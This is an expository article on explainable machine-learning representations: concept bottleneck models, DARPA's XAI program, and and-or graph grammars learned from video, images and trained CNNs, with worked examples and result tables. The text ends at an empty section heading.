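# Explainable representations for analytics and autonomy: learning concepts that people can inspect and correct

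## What it means to inspect and correct a system's concepts

An explainable representation is a part of a machine-learning system that people can read and, if the design allows it, change. Developers use such representations in classifiers, which assign an input such as a photograph to one of several categories, and in robots and other systems that act. A simple example is a bird classifier that first scores a list of properties, such as wing colour, beak shape and chest pattern, and then computes the species from those scores alone. Suppose it labels a photograph of a song sparrow, which has a striped chest, as a chipping sparrow, a similar bird with a plain chest. The photographer reads the list, sees that the score for "striped chest" is close to zero and sets it to one. The classifier then recomputes the species and gets song sparrow.

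Real classifiers work like the one in the sparrow example. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one that identifies 200 species of bird and another that grades arthritis in knee X-rays.

A concept is a property, part or step that has a name people understand and that a system detects or uses, such as "striped chest" for a bird or "push the cap" for a robot that opens bottles. A representation is the internal form in which a system holds what it has learned and what it perceives. In the sparrow example, the part that matters is the list of scores. An intervention, such as the photographer's edit, replaces a predicted concept value with another and recomputes the answer. A robot chooses its next action from what it observes by following a rule called a policy, which a person may also want to read and change. The usual alternative to a system with readable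 concepts is an opaque model, which developers train for the same task without requiring that its internal values be readable. Anyone with the file can print every number in an opaque model, but no number has to stand for a concept such as stripes.

### Readable by design or explained afterwards

The owner of an opaque bird classifier can still explain its answers by applying a second method after training. One method varies the input, records how the output changes and fits a simpler model to the pattern. Another uses a probe, a small model that predicts a named concept from the trained network's internal values. Koh and colleagues compared probes on ordinary networks with models they built around the concepts from the start. On the X-rays, the best probe had an average concept error (root mean square) of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the purpose-built models. On the birds, the probe got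 about 9% of the concept values wrong, compared with 3% for the purpose-built models.

The bigger problem with probes is that nobody knows how to alter a network's internal values so as to change one concept and nothing else. Even if a probe predicts "narrow joint space" perfectly, it is therefore hard to test whether the narrow joint affected the grade. Koh and colleagues call such interpretations "suggestive but fraught". In the sparrow classifier, by contrast, the score for stripes lies on the only path from photograph to species. A probe's reading is not on the network's path to its answer, so removing the probe changes none of the answers.

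### Reading, dependence and response

People who call a system interpretable may mean that a person can read its representation, that its decisions depend on that representation, or that changing the representation changes the behaviour as the person expects. These properties do not necessarily go together. A system can display concepts that it does not use, or rely on its concepts and still respond badly to a correction, and Koh and colleagues encountered both problems.

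One network predicts both a bird's attributes and its species from the same internal features. It was the most accurate of the bird classifiers compared, and it gives a readable list of attributes with each answer. But correcting the entry for stripes doesn't change the species, because the network doesn't use the list to compute it. An intermediate design feeds both the list and the raw image to the final stage. A correction then has some effect, but information about the stripes may still reach the final stage through the image, so nobody can change that one concept in isolation.

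One of the X-ray models failed in a way that is harder to spot. Its grade depended entirely on ten predicted concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. But the researchers had trained both stages together with very little weight on getting the concepts right, and the predicted values did not match the named concepts as well as they should have. Replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error. In models that tracked the concepts more closely, supplying just two true values reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

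Accuracy figures do not reliably predict how well a system responds to correction. When Koh and colleagues replaced the final stage with a simpler, linear one, corrections helped less, although accuracy on both concepts and grades had been similar before any correction. They could not explain why. Testing whether a system responds properly to correction therefore requires correcting it many times and checking the results.

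The person's expectation can also be wrong. An intervention changes a value inside the model but doesn't change the patient's knee. Koh and colleagues imagine a case where swelling accompanies severe arthritis but doesn't cause it. Entering the true value for swelling may then make the model's grade more accurate, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude that reducing the swelling would reduce the arthritis.

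### DARPA's program

The subject takes its name from a project that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Defense Department's research agency, funded as part of a larger program on explainable AI. DARPA formulated the program in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of a toolkit for explainable AI. DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), attributes the lack of explanation in AI to the success of learned models. Early AI systems reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, and they could produce a trace of their steps, but they were expensive to build and brittle in the real world. The learned models that replaced them performed better but were harder to explain, and DARPA included a chart of this trade-off.

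DARPA picked two problem areas. In data analytics, algorithms search large collections of video, images and other data and recommend items to an intelligence analyst. An item might be a clip in which two trucks appear to be loading. The analyst has to discard false alarms, notice when the algorithm's performance drifts, and judge whether an item supports or contradicts a hypothesis. In autonomy, an operator directs a drone or other autonomous system through a series of missions, reviews afterwards why it acted as it did, and decides which tasks to delegate to it next. Choosing these two areas let DARPA cover both classification, which the analyst's algorithms perform, and reinforcement learning, in which the operator's system learns a policy from rewards.

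*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing for prospective applicants by the program's manager, lists six questions these users would ask: why the system did what it did, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and "How do I correct an error?" The slides pair each question with a statement that a user of the future system could make, and the last is paired with "I know why you erred". Knowing why a system erred is a smaller achievement than correcting the error, since a photographer may know that the classifier missed the stripes but have no way to add them.

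DARPA's plan for measuring explanations covered user satisfaction, the user's mental model of the system (including whether the user could predict how to intervene), task performance and trust. It also listed correctability, which meant identifying errors, correcting them and continuing to train the system, but marked it "extra credit". DARPA's call for proposals described correcting mistakes as "beyond the reach of most current machine learning techniques". *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) still included correctability in its general framework, but not in its measures for the first evaluations.

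The rest of the evaluation plan was demanding. Gunning and Aha maintain that no automatic score can settle whether an explanation works, so the plan called for experiments with people. Eleven teams built systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory acted as evaluator. In the first phase, of 18 months, each team chose its own test problem. DARPA's call had the evaluator set common problems for the second phase, of 30 months, which matters because results on eleven private problems are hard to compare. The experiments were to cover four conditions:

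- the new system without explanations;
- the same system with an explanation for every decision;
- the same system with partial explanations;
- a state-of-the-art opaque system as the control.

Comparing the system with and without its explanations isolates what the explanations contribute. The opaque control tests whether a better system that nobody can read would help users more than the readable one.

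DARPA funded both models designed to be readable and methods for explaining models afterward. "Interpretable models" were meant to learn readable structure from the start. "Model induction" was meant to experiment on any finished model and infer an approximate, explainable one. "Deep explanation" included both approaches, since it could mean training a neural network to have more readable features or training a second network to write explanations of the first. DARPA's call named stochastic grammars as one candidate for interpretable models and cited work by Song-Chun Zhu's group as an example. These grammars are rules for composing wholes out of parts, with a probability on each choice.

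### The UCLA project

Zhu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), went on to lead one of the eleven teams. *Learning and Communicating Explainable Representations for Analytics and Autonomy* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) lists his co-investigators as Ying Nian Wu at UCLA, Sinisa Todorovic at Oregon State University and Joyce Chai at Michigan State University. The team was one of three that took on both of DARPA's problem areas, analytics and autonomy, and it planned to use a single framework for both. Its analytics test cases included a network of video cameras, and its autonomy test cases included robots doing household tasks in a virtual kitchen.

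The plan combined deep neural networks, and-or graphs and predicate calculus, according to Gunning's 2017 progress update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Neural networks extract features from images and video. An and-or graph arranges these features into a hierarchy of parts or steps, with alternatives. Predicate calculus is the logic of statements about objects and their relations. Gunning and Aha describe a system with a "performer" that perceives the scene or plans the task and outputs its interpretation as a graph, and an "explainer" that finds the part of the graph relevant to a user's question and answers in a dialogue. In *X-ToM* (2019), a framework from the project, the dialogue uses three such graphs. They represent the machine's own interpretation, what the machine infers about the person's interpretation, and how the person probably pictures the machine's interpretation.

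The explanations were planned at three levels. One, explanation by composition, gives the parts and surroundings behind a conclusion. For example, Yixin Zhu's undated talk slides on the project explain why an image patch is a human face by adding up evidence from the whole face, from the eyes, nose and mouth, and from the surrounding head and shoulders. Another, explanation by cause and counterfactual, predicts what would have happened if the system had taken a different action.

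Explanation by utility concerns what the system was trying to gain. The slides describe a game in which robot scouts look for a safe path across unknown ground, and the worth of a plan is

value = θ_T φ_T + θ_R φ_R + θ_B φ_B + θ_D φ_D + …

Each φ measures one result (time used, resources collected, bombs defused, area explored), and each θ is the importance of that result to the human commander. The scouts start without the θs and estimate them from the plans the commander accepts or rejects. They can justify a detour by pointing to the term it improves.

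The stated goal in the slides was justified trust, meaning how well a person can tell which cases a system will get right and which it will get wrong. Correction is much less prominent. Gunning's summary of the project lists the three levels of explanation but no way for users to repair the graph. In his summary of the University of Texas at Dallas team's work, by contrast, users explore and correct the underlying model. The scout game comes closest to allowing correction, since the commander's rejections change later plans, but they revise only the robots' estimate of the commander's priorities.

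The slides also give a formula for interpretability, the entropy of p(parse graph | image), where a parse graph is one complete reading of one input. Entropy is low when nearly all the probability falls on a single reading and high when it is spread over many. The system should stop adding detail once the entropy gets too high, because further detail would be speculation. This is a sensible stopping rule but an odd definition of interpretability, because entropy measures how certain the system is, and a confident mistake scores as well as a confident success. It also doesn't measure whether a person can read the graph or get a useful response by changing it.

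### Graphs of steps and lists of concepts

Work on readable representations falls into two families. In the first, the representation is an and-or graph. An and-node splits a thing into parts or steps. For example, opening a medicine bottle might consist of grasping it, freeing the cap and pulling the cap off. An or-node lists alternatives with probabilities, so freeing the cap might mean twisting it or pushing it down and then twisting. The terminal nodes at the bottom are basic actions, parts or image features. Choosing one branch at each or-node reached produces the parse graph for a particular bottle. If a person sees that the system chose a plain twist for a child-proof cap, they can point to the branch that is wrong. And-or graphs suit tasks in which order or arrangement matters, such as robot plans, events in video, and bodies whose parts stand in fixed relations.

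The second family uses a flat list of concepts, as the sparrow classifier does. A concept bottleneck model computes f(g(x)). The concept detector g turns the input x into k concept values, and the label predictor f computes the answer from those values alone. Koh and colleagues used 112 yes-or-no attributes for the birds and ten graded clinical findings for the knees. A list has no built-in way to represent order, so "cap pushed" and "cap twisted" look the same whichever came first. The training examples need concept labels as well as answers. However, a person can make a correction by changing one entry. Lists suit classification tasks in which experts already share a vocabulary and the answer depends on which properties are present and how strongly. Knee arthritis fits well because radiologists use the same findings to assign the grade.

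## Learning an and-or graph from examples

And-or graphs entered computer vision as grammars for images. Zhu and Mumford (2007), in *A Stochastic Grammar of Images*, defined one by six components: a root node for the whole object or scene, the and-nodes and or-nodes, the terminal nodes, the relations between nodes, the set of all arrangements the graph can produce, and a probability model. Their graph for clocks splits a clock into hands, frame and numbers. Or-nodes below these parts offer two hands or three, several kinds of ring for the frame, and Arabic or Roman numerals, and any of the parts may be missing. Relations govern how the parts fit together, so the hands share a hinge, the rings share a centre and the numbers sit around it in a circle. (Robot planners use the same name for a graph that breaks a goal into the conditions for reaching it, as in *A Framework for Task and Motion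 Planning based on Expanding AND/OR Graphs* (2025).)

### The probability of a parse graph

A parse graph for one particular clock holds the branch taken at each or-node and the place of each part. Zhu and Mumford give it the probability

p(pg) = (1/Z) · exp(−E(pg))

E(pg) = Σ λ_v(branch taken at or-node v) + Σ λ_t(appearance of node t) + Σ λ_ij(fit between nodes i and j)

E is the total energy, and parse graphs with lower energy are more probable. The divisor Z is the sum of exp(−E) over every parse graph that the and-or graph allows, so the probabilities add up to one. At an or-node, the energy of a branch is minus the logarithm of its frequency in the training examples, so the first sum becomes a product of frequencies in exp(−E). Suppose 80% of the clocks have two hands and 30% have Roman numerals. For a two-handed clock with Roman numerals, the first sum contributes a factor of 0.8 ×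 0.3 = 0.24. Every other term multiplies this by a factor that is small if, for example, the hands don't meet.

The relation terms matter a great deal in images. Zhu and Mumford describe an experiment that generated random clocks from branch frequencies alone, which had the right parts in the wrong places. The learning procedure then added relations one at a time, each time choosing the relation on which generated and real clocks differed most. The clocks became more realistic as the procedure matched the parts' positions, their relative sizes, the hinge between the hands, and which part contained which.

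Without the appearance and relation terms, the model is a stochastic context-free grammar, which linguists use for sentences. "Context-free" means that a symbol has the same possible expansions, with the same probabilities, wherever it appears. The parts of a phrase in a sentence follow one another, so the grammar needs no other information to put them together. *Stochastic And-Or Grammars* (Tu, 2015) defines a version between this and the full model, which allows relations only among the parts of a single and-node and treats each relation as a condition that either holds or fails. The probability of a valid parse is then the product of the probabilities at its or-nodes. Tu showed that any stochastic context-free grammar can be written in this form, with "comes directly after" as the relation.

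With the graph and a set of parsed examples, it is easy to estimate branch probabilities by counting, but getting the graph is harder. Writing one by hand soon becomes impractical because the number of ways to divide an image patch grows exponentially with the patch's size. Zhu and Mumford reported in 2007 that nobody had yet done significant work on discovering the hierarchy automatically.

### From a memorised list to a graph

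Learning the nodes and probabilities of an and-or graph from example sequences or images is called grammar induction. Tu, Pavlovskaia and Zhu (2013), in *Unsupervised Structure Learning of Stochastic And-Or Grammars*, published an algorithm for it that works on events and images alike. The examples must already consist of terminal nodes, such as basic actions, but nobody has to parse them. The algorithm looks for the graph G with the highest posterior probability given the examples x₁, x₂ and so on:

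P(G | examples) ∝ exp(−α · size of G) × P(x₁ | G) × P(x₂ | G) × …

On a log scale, a graph's score is its log-likelihood, which measures how well it fits the examples, minus α times its size. Tu and colleagues measure size as the number of bits needed to encode the nodes. Counting edges is simpler and shows the same trade-off between fit and size.

In an invented example, the algorithm learns from ten recordings of people making drinks. In four the person takes a mug and adds tea, in three a mug and coffee, and in three a glass and tea. Every recording ends with "pour". The algorithm starts from a trivial graph with one branch of the root or-node for each recording. After merging duplicates, this graph has three branches with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Each branch leads to an and-node with three steps, for 12 edges in all. The log-likelihood is 4 ln 0.4 + 3 ln 0.3 + 3 ln 0.3 = −10.89.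 No graph can fit these recordings better, because the probabilities already equal the observed frequencies. But the graph is as long as the list it came from, and it gives every other drink a probability of zero.

The algorithm then repeatedly adds a fragment, which is a small piece of graph that can replace material in several examples at once. Tu and colleagues use and-or fragments, each of which is an and-node whose parts are all or-nodes. In the drinks example, a good candidate has two parts, "mug or glass" followed by "tea or coffee", and covers four combinations, three of which occur in the recordings. The algorithm searches for the and-node and its or-nodes together because adding either kind alone causes problems. With lone and-nodes, such as "mug, then tea", it could not learn the many valid combinations that never appear in a small set of recordings. Adding a lone or-node, such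 as "tea or coffee", usually lowers the score even when the node belongs in the true graph.

The algorithm scores a candidate using two tables, so it does not have to parse every example again. One table lists how often each combination occurs, here 4, 3, 3 and 0, and the other lists what comes before and after each combination. The candidate fits less well if the choice of ingredient depends on the choice of vessel, or if either depends on the surrounding steps. The probability of each branch is the fraction of replacements that used it, so "mug" and "tea" both get 0.7.

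After this step, the drinks graph has an and-node with three parts (vessel, ingredient and "pour") and two or-nodes with two branches each, for a total of seven edges. Its log-likelihood on the recordings is 2 × (7 ln 0.7 + 3 ln 0.3) = −12.22, which is 1.33 lower than the memorising graph's. But it has five fewer edges, so it scores better overall when the penalty per edge is more than 1.33 / 5, or about 0.27.

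The algorithm stops when no remaining fragment would raise the score. Since it adds the best fragment it can find at each step, it may settle on a graph that is not the best overall. Tu and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping several candidate graphs at once or restarting from random points. Their prototype took a few minutes on a desktop computer to learn from 5,000 examples with more than ten terminal nodes each.

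A person reading the seven-edge graph can see that it allows coffee in a glass, with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, although nobody in the recordings made one. This may be a sensible generalisation, since ten recordings can easily miss a drink that people do make. But if the glasses crack, the reader will want to forbid that combination. Deleting the "glass" branch would also remove tea in a glass, and deleting "coffee" would also remove coffee in a mug. The reader has to either add a relation that rules out the pair, which raises the probabilities of the other three drinks to 0.54, 0.23 and 0.23, or restructure the graph so that "glass" leads only to tea. The restructured graph has ten edges and fits the recordings as well as the memorising graph does.

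| Graph | Edges | Log-likelihood | Coffee in a glass | Score if an edge costs 0.35 | Score if an edge costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised list | 12 | −10.89 | 0 | −15.09 | −16.89 |
| "Glass" leads only to tea | 10 | −10.89 | 0 | −14.39 | −15.89 |
| Two independent or-nodes | 7 | −12.22 | 0.09 | −14.67 | −15.72 |

Whether the best graph allows coffee in a glass therefore depends on α. The recordings do not determine α, so a researcher chooses it. Tu and colleagues set it to 0.5 in one experiment, with size measured on their own scale.

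### Tests on events and images

For events, Tu and colleagues used 61 videos of indoor activities such as making a phone call, with 55 for training and six for testing. People had marked when each basic action began and ended, so the experiment tested only structure learning, not action detection. The researchers also made a harder version of the data by randomly labeling each instance of sitting and standing, the two most frequent actions, as one of three subtypes. This imitates a detector that labels the same action differently when the posture or camera angle changes.

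The score is an F-measure, which is 1 when the events found by the grammar cover exactly the same stretches of video as the events people marked. Tu and colleagues compared their algorithm with ADIOS, a program designed to learn the grammar of natural languages, and with an earlier event-grammar method from Zhu's group. They ran their own algorithm in three ways. One treated each combination of simultaneous actions as a single symbol, another grouped simultaneous actions first and then learned their order, and the third learned the grouping and the order together.

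| Method | Original videos | Sitting and standing split |
|---|---|---|
| ADIOS | 0.810 | 0.204 |
| Earlier event-grammar method | 0.756 | 0.582 |
| Tu and colleagues, combinations as symbols | 0.831 | 0.702 |
| Tu and colleagues, simultaneous actions first | 0.768 | 0.624 |
| Tu and colleagues, both relations together | 0.767 | 0.813 |

There were only six test videos, so the differences in the first column mean little. The second column is more informative. When two actions had inconsistent labels, ADIOS lost three quarters of its score, while the version that learned both relations together improved slightly, apparently because the inconsistent labels stopped it from building false events out of long stretches of sitting or standing.

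For images, Tu and colleagues first used artificial sketches of animal faces generated from a known grammar, and their algorithm came much closer to that grammar than an earlier method did. They then took 320 real pictures of bears, cats, cows and wolves and measured perplexity on pictures left out of training. Perplexity is one divided by the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the grammar gives to a new picture, so lower is better. The new algorithm scored 67.5 and the earlier method 129.4, so the new grammar gave a typical unseen face nearly twice the probability. These results are good evidence that the algorithm finds compact graphs that generalise, but Tu and colleagues did not test whether people can read the graphs.

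### Parsing

Parsing uses the graph in the other direction. It starts from the observed terminal nodes and finds the parse graph most likely to have produced them. Tu's bottom-up method begins with single terminal nodes, joins pairs of them wherever an and-node permits, then joins the results into larger groups, keeping only the most probable way of building each group. When a group covers the whole input and matches the root, the parser traces back the branches it used.

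The number of possible groups can make this very slow. In a sentence of m words, a phrase of i words must be continuous, so it can be in only m − i + 1 places. In an image, any set of patches might belong together, and the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of patches. Tu proved that finding the best parse is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem becomes manageable if few groupings are valid, for example if every part of an image must be a rectangle.

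Zhu and Mumford's parser for images also uses the graph to look for parts that the detectors missed. If it has found two of an object's three parts, the and-node and its relations indicate where the third should be, and the parser checks there. In a kitchen scene, the parser used some rectangles that a detector had found to propose others, including ones that were partly hidden.

For events still in progress, researchers often use an Earley parser, which reads the steps in order. It keeps a list of the unfinished rules that agree with the steps so far and marks how much of each rule has already happened. It updates this list with three operations. Prediction adds the rules that could begin next, scanning moves the mark past a step that has just occurred, and completion closes a finished part and moves the mark past it in the larger rule. The terminal nodes right after the marks are the possible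 next steps. With the seven-edge drinks graph, the parser predicts tea with probability 0.7 and coffee with 0.3 after either vessel. With the ten-edge graph, it predicts tea with probability 0.57 after "mug" and 1 after "glass".

### Predicting activities in video

*Predicting Human Activities Using Stochastic Grammar* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2017), partly funded by DARPA's explainable AI program, applied an Earley parser to video to predict what a person would do next. This often requires knowing more than the last step. For example, someone who has just closed a microwave will need to open it again if they are heating food, but may be finished with it if they are cleaning it.

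Their and-or graph has two layers. The upper layer describes an activity, such as microwaving food, as a sequence of sub-activities with alternatives. The lower layer splits each sub-activity into the person's action, the objects involved and the objects' affordances. Affordances are labels for how an object is being or could be used, such as "openable". The researchers learned the upper layer with a modified version of ADIOS, which represents each training sequence as a path through a network of sub-activities. Segments shared by many paths become and-nodes, and units that can replace each other in the same context become or-nodes.

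The data were 120 videos with depth information, in which four people performed ten activities. The researchers tested the system on each person in turn after training it on the other three. The system divided each video into segments and labelled them using the output of neural-network detectors, then revised the labels to agree better with the grammar. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for the current frame and the following three seconds. An LSTM is a neural network for sequences, and ATCRF is an earlier statistical model of people and objects.

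| Method | Action now | Affordance now | Action, next 3 s | Affordance, next 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0 | 8.3 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| LSTM | 36.4 | 42.3 | 24.1 | 31.2 |
| ATCRF | 70.3 | 85.4 | 49.6 | 67.2 |
| And-or graph | 76.5 | 82.4 | 55.2 | 73.5 |

The and-or graph's lead over the LSTM is less impressive than it looks, because the LSTM used the same features but saw only ten frames at a time, less than a second of video, so it could not learn how a whole activity unfolds. The lead over ATCRF is smaller but more convincing. The and-or graph predicted affordances better than ATCRF even though it detected them slightly worse, which suggests that its advantage came at least partly from modelling the order of events. In one video of a person stacking objects, the detectors labelled 50.9% of the actions correctly, and reasoning with the grammar raised this to 86.7%.

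Wrong detections often produced a sequence that the grammar did not allow. If the segments were roughly right, the revision step could repair the labels. Otherwise Qi and colleagues generated a collection of valid sequences, found the one that shared the longest series of steps with the detected sequence, and made the prediction from it. This is a reasonable way to get a prediction, but an analyst who asks why the system expects the microwave to open would see a tidy parse of a sequence that the detectors did not produce. The display would have to mark which steps came from the video and which from the repair.

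These scores come from 2017 video systems. Researchers have continued to add readable structure to neural networks, though not always as a grammar. *SymAnt* (2026) describes a system that predicts long series of actions after seeing as little as 5% of a cooking video. The system's readable structure is a network of facts about objects, such as that a bowl can be held, and about which objects tend to occur together. The system builds this network automatically from training annotations and merges it with a description of the objects in view.

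### Entropy and readability

The entropy that Yixin Zhu's talk slides use as a measure of interpretability is, in bits,

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possible parse graphs. If a system gives one reading a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, H is 0.47 bits. If it gives each 0.5, H is 1 bit, so the first system counts as more interpretable.

The measure does not distinguish between the drinks graphs. Each of the ten recordings has exactly one parse under the memorised list, the ten-edge graph and the seven-edge graph, so the entropy is zero for all three, although they differ in length and in what they allow. The entropy would still be zero if N17 and N42 replaced "mug" and "tea", even though nobody would understand the resulting reading.

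A correction can also lower the entropy and make the answer worse. Suppose the person's hand hides the vessel, so the detector can't tell a mug from a glass, but the coffee is visible. The seven-edge graph assigns a probability of 0.7 to the mug and 0.3 to the glass, an entropy of 0.88 bits. If a reader has forbidden coffee in a glass, the mug's probability rises to 1 and the entropy falls to zero. If the vessel is actually a glass, the system is now more interpretable by this measure even though its answer is less accurate.

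Entropy is still worth showing to users. If the system assigns equal probability to "loading a truck" and "unloading a truck", an analyst should know that, and two readable parses are more useful than one confident guess. Low entropy also results partly from how the graph was learned. Tu and colleagues scored each example by its single best parse to save computation, and they note that this shortcut favours unambiguous grammars.

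### Where induction goes wrong

Mistakes in the terminal nodes carry over into the learned graph. If a detector cuts one long stir into three short ones, or gives the same posture two labels, the algorithm looks for structure in those errors. The fall of ADIOS from 0.810 to 0.204 shows how much damage they can do. Merging too early also causes mistakes. When Tu and colleagues made their algorithm group simultaneous actions before learning their order, it often treated different combinations as equivalent and could not undo this later. For images, one response to unreliable terminal nodes is to take them from features that a trained neural network already detects.

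A graph learned from a few examples can fit them too closely and reject valid behaviour, or generalise too freely and accept nonsense. In *Activity Grammars for Temporal Action Segmentation*, Gong, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to limit both errors by using key actions, which occur in every example of an activity. For making coffee, the key action might be "pour coffee". Their algorithm divides each example into the steps before, between and after the key actions. Within each division, if one action always comes before another, the grammar fixes that order. Actions with no consistent order go into a group, from which the grammar draws repeatedly until it draws a stop symbol. With four examples, two actions can easily occur in the same order by chance, and the grammar then requires that order. The grammar can also be too permissive, because it allows the actions in a group to occur in any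 order and any number of times, so it would accept adding sugar five times.

Those repetitions were deliberate, because Gong and colleagues criticised earlier activity grammars, including Qi's, for lacking the recursive rules needed to express an action repeated any number of times. They used their grammar to correct the output of neural networks that label video frame by frame, and reported better results on two sets of cooking videos. This correction assumes that people's actions follow the grammar, so it could remove the unusual steps that an analyst is looking for.

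Some nodes have no natural name, because the score in Tu and colleagues' algorithm rewards fragments that make the graph shorter and has no term for whether people have a word for them. One node learned in their event experiment corresponds to picking up trash and throwing it away, which is easy to name. But in an image grammar, the terminal nodes may be short strokes at particular angles, and a useful fragment could join part of an ear to part of a forehead. Developers can show such a node as a picture, but a user would struggle to say what is wrong with it. The problem is smaller when the terminal nodes are familiar actions, as in a robot's grammar for opening medicine bottles.

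### Language models as sources of structure

Some recent systems avoid the naming problem by having a language model propose the structure. *Foundation Molecular Grammar* renders molecules as images, has a multimodal model describe them in words, and uses the model's knowledge of chemistry to build a grammar of molecular parts. Each part comes with a description that a chemist can check. In *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026), a language model extracted goals for the game Minecraft from 514 wiki pages and 859 recipe files, and listed the preconditions and results of each goal. The system linked the goals into one graph by comparing their meanings.

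*Procedural Memory for Language Agents* also points out that this approach is circular, because a language model writes the graph that is supposed to correct language models' tendency to put steps in the wrong order. The graph is therefore only a hypothesis until someone verifies it. Written instructions also have gaps. *Task Graph Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Procedural Activity Understanding in Egocentric Videos* (2025) argues that recipes often leave out the many ways people carry out a procedure, and describes a method that instead learns task graphs from the actions in first-person video.

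One way to check a proposed grammar is to test it on examples it should reject. *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (2026) presents Autogrammar, in which a language model proposes a grammar, tests it and revises it. The loop ends when the grammar accepts all the valid examples and rejects all the invalid ones, or when the program reaches a resource limit. For three languages that engineers use to search computer logs, the grammars averaged 91% to 100% precision on new data and matched or beat a professionally maintained grammar. The drinks recordings contain no invalid examples. A single failed attempt at coffee in a glass would have settled a question that the algorithm had to decide using the penalty for adding an edge.

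*HiSkill* (2026) describes a system that builds a graph of skills from the records of software agents. It takes reusable procedures from successful attempts, and warnings and recovery steps from failed ones. Each skill consists of basic operations, much as an and-node consists of parts. But a language model helps choose among the skills while the agent works, so a person can see from the graph which options the agent has, but not how likely it is to take each one.

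Log-search languages are a favourable case because a program can check whether a query is valid, whereas human activities and images have no such checker. Language models also have trouble with complex or unfamiliar grammars. Li, Chen and Yu (2026) found in *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* that performance collapsed when rules were deeply nested or offered many branches. They also replaced meaningful keywords with invented ones, which showed that the models had relied on the keywords more than on the rules. A language model can therefore probably help more with a graph whose nodes are called "mug" and "tea" than with one whose nodes are called N17 and N42, even though people most need help reading the second.

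## Building a graph of parts on a trained neural network

A neural network trained to classify images already detects features that could serve as the terminal nodes of an and-or graph, but many of these features do not correspond to any one part of an object.

The networks here are convolutional neural networks, whose layers consist largely of filters. A filter passes over the image, or over the output of the layer below, and produces a feature map, which is a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responds at each position. Each position is a unit. Filters in the early layers mostly respond to edges, colours and textures, and filters in the late layers to larger shapes. But a single late filter may respond to both the head and the leg of a cat, so anyone who labels it "cat's head" will misread the network whenever a leg activates it.

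*Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, a survey by Zhang and Zhu (2018), describes a network that classified whether people in photographs were wearing lipstick. Covering the mouth, or pasting in a different one, barely changed the network's score, because it relied on other features of the face that tend to accompany lipstick. A list of the parts behind each answer would reveal this reliance, even when high accuracy on test photographs does not.

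Quanshi Zhang, Ying Nian Wu, Song-Chun Zhu and colleagues published three remedies in 2017 and 2018, partly with funding from DARPA's explainable AI program. The explanatory graph separates the patterns mixed together in each filter of a trained network. Active question-answering builds an and-or graph on a trained network with help from a person. The interpretable network changes the training procedure to push each filter towards a single part.

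### Separating the patterns within a filter

The explanatory graph relies on an object's parts keeping roughly the same arrangement. If a filter responds to a horse's ear, other filters should respond to nearby parts at about the same distance and in the same direction in every image. A response to a stray patch of texture has no such regular neighbours. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs*, use this difference to separate parts from noise without any part labels.

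The graph has one layer for each network layer that the researchers select. For VGG-16, a standard image network of the time, they chose four of its thirteen convolutional layers. Each filter in a chosen layer gets a fixed number of nodes (20 or 40 in VGG-16), and each node is meant to capture one pattern among that filter's responses. A node stores a usual position and links to 15 nodes in the graph layer above. Learning runs from the top layer down:

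1. In the top layer, the algorithm learns only the usual position of each node.
2. In the next layer down, it gives the nodes random positions to start with.
3. For every response in the training images, it calculates how well each of the filter's nodes accounts for it. A spare "none" option absorbs responses that no node explains.
4. It moves each node towards the responses that the node explains, and picks the 15 nodes above that best predict where those responses occur.
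5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for 20 rounds, then moves down a layer.

To find a node V in a new image, the algorithm scores every unit x in the filter's feature map and takes the highest:

score(V, x) = (response at x) × γ × ∏ N(position of x | p_V′ + μ_V − μ_V′, σ²)^(1/15)

The product runs over the 15 linked nodes V′. Each μ is a node's usual position, p_V′ is the position where the algorithm has already found V′ in this image, N is a bell curve and γ is a constant. Suppose a head node usually lies at (30, 20) and an ear node at (26, 10). If the head is at (50, 40) in a new image, the ear should be near (46, 30). A response of the ear's filter at (47, 31) then scores well. An equally strong response at (20, 70) scores badly, and the algorithm assigns it to another of the filter's nodes or to "none".

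Zhang and colleagues measured location instability to test whether each node consistently detects the same part. They took the distance from a node's position to a labelled landmark, such as a bird's head, back or tail, divided it by the image's diagonal, and calculated the standard deviation across images. A detector that always finds the same part should have low instability. In VGG-16, the average instability was 0.140 for the original filters and 0.064 for the graph's nodes. In ResNet-50, it was 0.133 for the filters and 0.085 for the nodes.

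This comparison favours the graph, because the learning procedure selects nodes for stable positions. A better test is whether the nodes help with a task they were not built for. The researchers gave the system three boxed examples of an animal's head, and it retrieved the related graph nodes and used them to find heads in new images. On birds, the predicted centre was off by 8.6% of the object's diagonal on average, against 23.3% for the best of the other methods compared. The error on six kinds of animal was 17.7%, against 24.4% for the runner-up, although several other methods did better on cows. Nodes found without part labels also did slightly better than nodes an earlier method had selected using such labels.

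Drawing a box is harder than finding a centre. When a predicted box had to overlap the labelled one by at least half to count as correct, the graph succeeded on 20.3% of images of the six animals, compared with 15.5% for the best competing detector.

Building the graph doesn't change the network, so its classification accuracy stays the same, and editing the graph cannot correct the network. A person can look at the image patches that activate a node and see which nodes occur together, but the nodes are unnamed, and Zhang and Zhu put their number in an explanatory graph at tens of thousands. Zhang and colleagues call the graph "just a rough representation" of the network's knowledge, and it handles textures poorly.

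### Growing an and-or graph by asking questions

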